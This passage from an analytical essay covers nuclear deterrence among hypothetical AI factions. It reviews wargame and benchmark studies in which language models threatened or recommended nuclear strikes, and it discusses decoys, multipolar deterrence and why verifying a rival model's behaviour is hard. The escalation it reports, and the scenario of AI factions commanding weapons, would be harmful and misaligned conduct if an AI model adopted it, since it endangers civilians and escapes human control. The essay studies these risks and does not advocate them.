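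The scoring is a more serious limit on what the games show about hostages. Territory decided the winner, and deaths did not affect the score. H in the deterrence condition was therefore close to zero for a model that played only to win, so it is unsurprising that nuclear threats failed to deter. Payne reminded the models how devastating nuclear war would be, as he writes in *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary on his university's website, but he found little sign of horror in their reasoning. The games are some evidence of what an AI faction might do if it did not value the people at risk, but they are poor evidence about a faction that did.

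Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models would soon replace the ones he tested, which has since happened. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that he also ran every game in English. In that study, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

A larger test without a score gave milder results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis questions, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons 8 to 23 percent of the time, and nearly all of those answers were threats. The model that chose to use nuclear weapons most often did so in 1.9 percent of its answers. The contrast with Payne's games suggests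 that the rewards and the opponent in those games strongly affected how the models behaved, although the two tests differ in many other ways.

The models' answers were also unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in random order, all five answers matched on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. If a faction's choices varied this much, a rival could not be sure what would deter it. Even a faction that used nuclear weapons in only 1.9 percent of its crises would have about a 17 percent chance of using them at least once in ten crises.

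### What could keep the balance

Factions of equal ability might all keep their weapons hidden, since each could test its camouflage against detectors as good as its rivals'. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could thwart a disarming strike and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. This protection depends on the factions staying close in ability. If one pulled ahead by several months of rapid progress, its rivals would still be using camouflage designed against older sensors.

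Having several factions also helps deter attacks. Suppose A would gain 10 by attacking B and can disarm B so thoroughly that A would lose only 5 to B's retaliation. If there is a 10 percent chance that a third faction, C, would punish the attack with 80 percent of its force, and C's full force could destroy things worth 100 to A, then C adds an expected loss of 8. The total of 13 exceeds the gain. However, C might prefer to stand aside and benefit while the others weakened each other, or A might make it an ally. With many factions, it would also be harder to tell who had attacked.

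Uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would work can protect both sides. Suppose A thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its strike would leave B only 2 percent of its weapons, and a 10 percent chance that decoys have fooled it and 60 percent would survive. On average, 7.8 percent of B's weapons would survive, so with H at 100 and G at 10, A gains on average by attacking. If the chance that decoys have fooled A rises to 15 percent, the average surviving share becomes 10.7 percent and A loses on average. A defender can therefore gain a good deal from a few convincing decoys. Uncertainty about the overall balance of power endangers both sides, because it lets each believe that it would win.

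A's uncertainty would not necessarily calm B. Even if B's decoys had deterred A, B might not know it and might launch at the first doubtful warning. Rendall and colleagues see the same danger between states.

Bargains would be more dependable if each side could check that the other was keeping them. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help monitor arms agreements and might let countries bind themselves to promises. An AI faction could, in principle, show a rival the code that controls its weapons, but the rival would need to know that no other copy was running elsewhere and that the faction would not replace the code later. Inspecting code is not enough to predict behaviour either. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make catastrophically escalatory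 decisions. More capable AIs might find a way to do this, but a faction would have to trust a test that its rival could have designed a model to pass.

Physical things are easier to check. Factions could count one another's launchers and interceptors from orbit, much as governments do now, and set limits on them. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites it as an agreement that restricted defences because they might undermine deterrence. Such a limit keeps s high by preventing either side from shooting down the weapons that survive.

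The most useful agreement for people would keep launchers and data centres away from cities. Satellites could check compliance, and a strong faction would lose little by agreeing. A weak faction that hid its launchers among civilians would give up some of its protection, so it would probably ask for something in return, such as a limit on its rival's interceptors. A strong faction that was close to being able to disarm its rival would have little reason to agree, so the bargain should be made while both sides still need it.
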